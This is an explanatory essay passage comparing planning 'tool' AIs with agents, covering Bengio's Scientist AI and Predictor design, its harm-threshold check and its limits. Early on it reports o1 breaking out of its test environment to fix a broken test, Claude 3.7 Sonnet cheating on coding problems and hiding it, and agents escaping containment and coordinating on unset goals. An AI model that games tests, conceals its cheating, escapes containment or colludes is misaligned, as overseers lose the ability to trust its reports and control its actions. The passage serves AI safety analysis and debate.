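The 2025 version of the argument relies more on what developers have seen. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, holds that AIs become more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. It adds that companies are building agents on purpose because customers and investors want them. Both models took initiative when they already had tools to act with, so the examples are weaker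 evidence that a model that could only write would do anything similar.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes to stop this drift by changing how AI is trained. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes agents that had recently escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had coordinated towards goals that nobody set. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative.

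*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to agents called Scientist AI, which would explain events and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it for research, or to check actions that an agent proposes. One safeguard is to ask it about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, because otherwise its forecast of an election, for example, might help bring about the predicted result. This safeguard is similar to Ngo's hypothetical planner, since in both cases the system answers about a world it is not acting on.

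*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, another program labels the data to separate facts from what people say. For example, it would change "The left-hand button starts the water" to "the manual claims that the left-hand button starts the water". The main program, called the Predictor, learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and can treat the claims and goals in its data as things to explain instead of adopting them. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone uses it, so the Predictor gets no reward if its forecast changes an election.

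If the whole system has to act, ordinary program code around the Predictor proposes the actions, and the Predictor estimates the harm. The code withholds an action when:

log(odds of harm if it acts) − log(odds of harm if it abstains) > α

Here α (alpha) is a limit that people set on how much an action may raise the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. Suppose the odds are 1 to 999 if the system does nothing and 4 to 996 if it acts. Acting makes the odds about four times as high, a difference of about 1.4 in natural logarithms. If α is 0.7, which allows the odds to double, the code blocks the action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must wait to install a software patch while another program compares the predicted consequences with such limits.

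Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-two chance, all 20 would occur together about one time in a million. Real errors are not independent, so the proof requires assuming that dangerous patterns of error are rare and that training does not favour them.

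The proof covers harm from goals hidden in the Predictor, but not unintentional mistakes or misuse. The program that labels the data exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

Yudkowsky's argument about search still applies to the whole system. A Predictor only estimates whether a given plan will work, but a few lines of code could run it on a million plans and pick the one most likely to succeed. The code and the Predictor would then search together. Unlike a model that plans and acts within one trained network, this design makes the search visible and puts a check on it, although anyone who can edit the code can remove the check.

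### Intelligence, danger and conversion

Karnofsky's tool and agent choose equally good actions from the same data because they share the step that chooses the action. To that extent, the claim that they are equally intelligent is true by construction. It doesn't extend to tasks in which the agent has to notice a slipping cup or recover from its own mistake, since a planner that answers once never has to do either. A correct plan also doesn't show that its author could have reached the goal. The program that tells Richard to save the world has a correct plan but no intelligence. The claim of equal intelligence holds best when the plan contains nearly all the work, as a finished proof does.

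The claim that the two systems are equally dangerous has much less support, and Yudkowsky did not make it, since he accepted that the hypothetical planner would be less dangerous. Harm requires both a plan and someone or something to carry it out, and whichever is harder to get makes the bigger difference. If someone only has to retype a DNA sequence and a laboratory will do the rest, the plan makes nearly all the difference. In the laboratory trial, carrying out the work was the harder part, since the novices had plenty of advice from language models but few completed the core tasks. Having a person read the plan first reduces the danger only if that person can tell a good plan from a bad one, which becomes less likely as plans go beyond what people can work out for themselves.

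*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that planners do not threaten humanity directly but would speed things up once agents arrived. It therefore considers developing agents faster and planners more slowly, so that the first agents would have less planning ability available to them. This approach would make sense only if agents were coming anyway and weaker ones gave people useful practice. It would also mean speeding up the more dangerous of the two.

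The evidence best supports the view that a system that writes plans can easily be turned into one that acts, at least where the plan's steps are commands a computer can run. In Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 took only minutes to write software that could steer the robot dog, although it still could not bring the ball back. The speed advantage Gwern describes gives companies a reason to connect planners to systems that carry out their plans, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their own Predictor could become part of an agent. So a planner's safety depends less on the fact that it only writes plans than on who can run it, which systems receive its output and whether someone must approve a plan before it is carried out.
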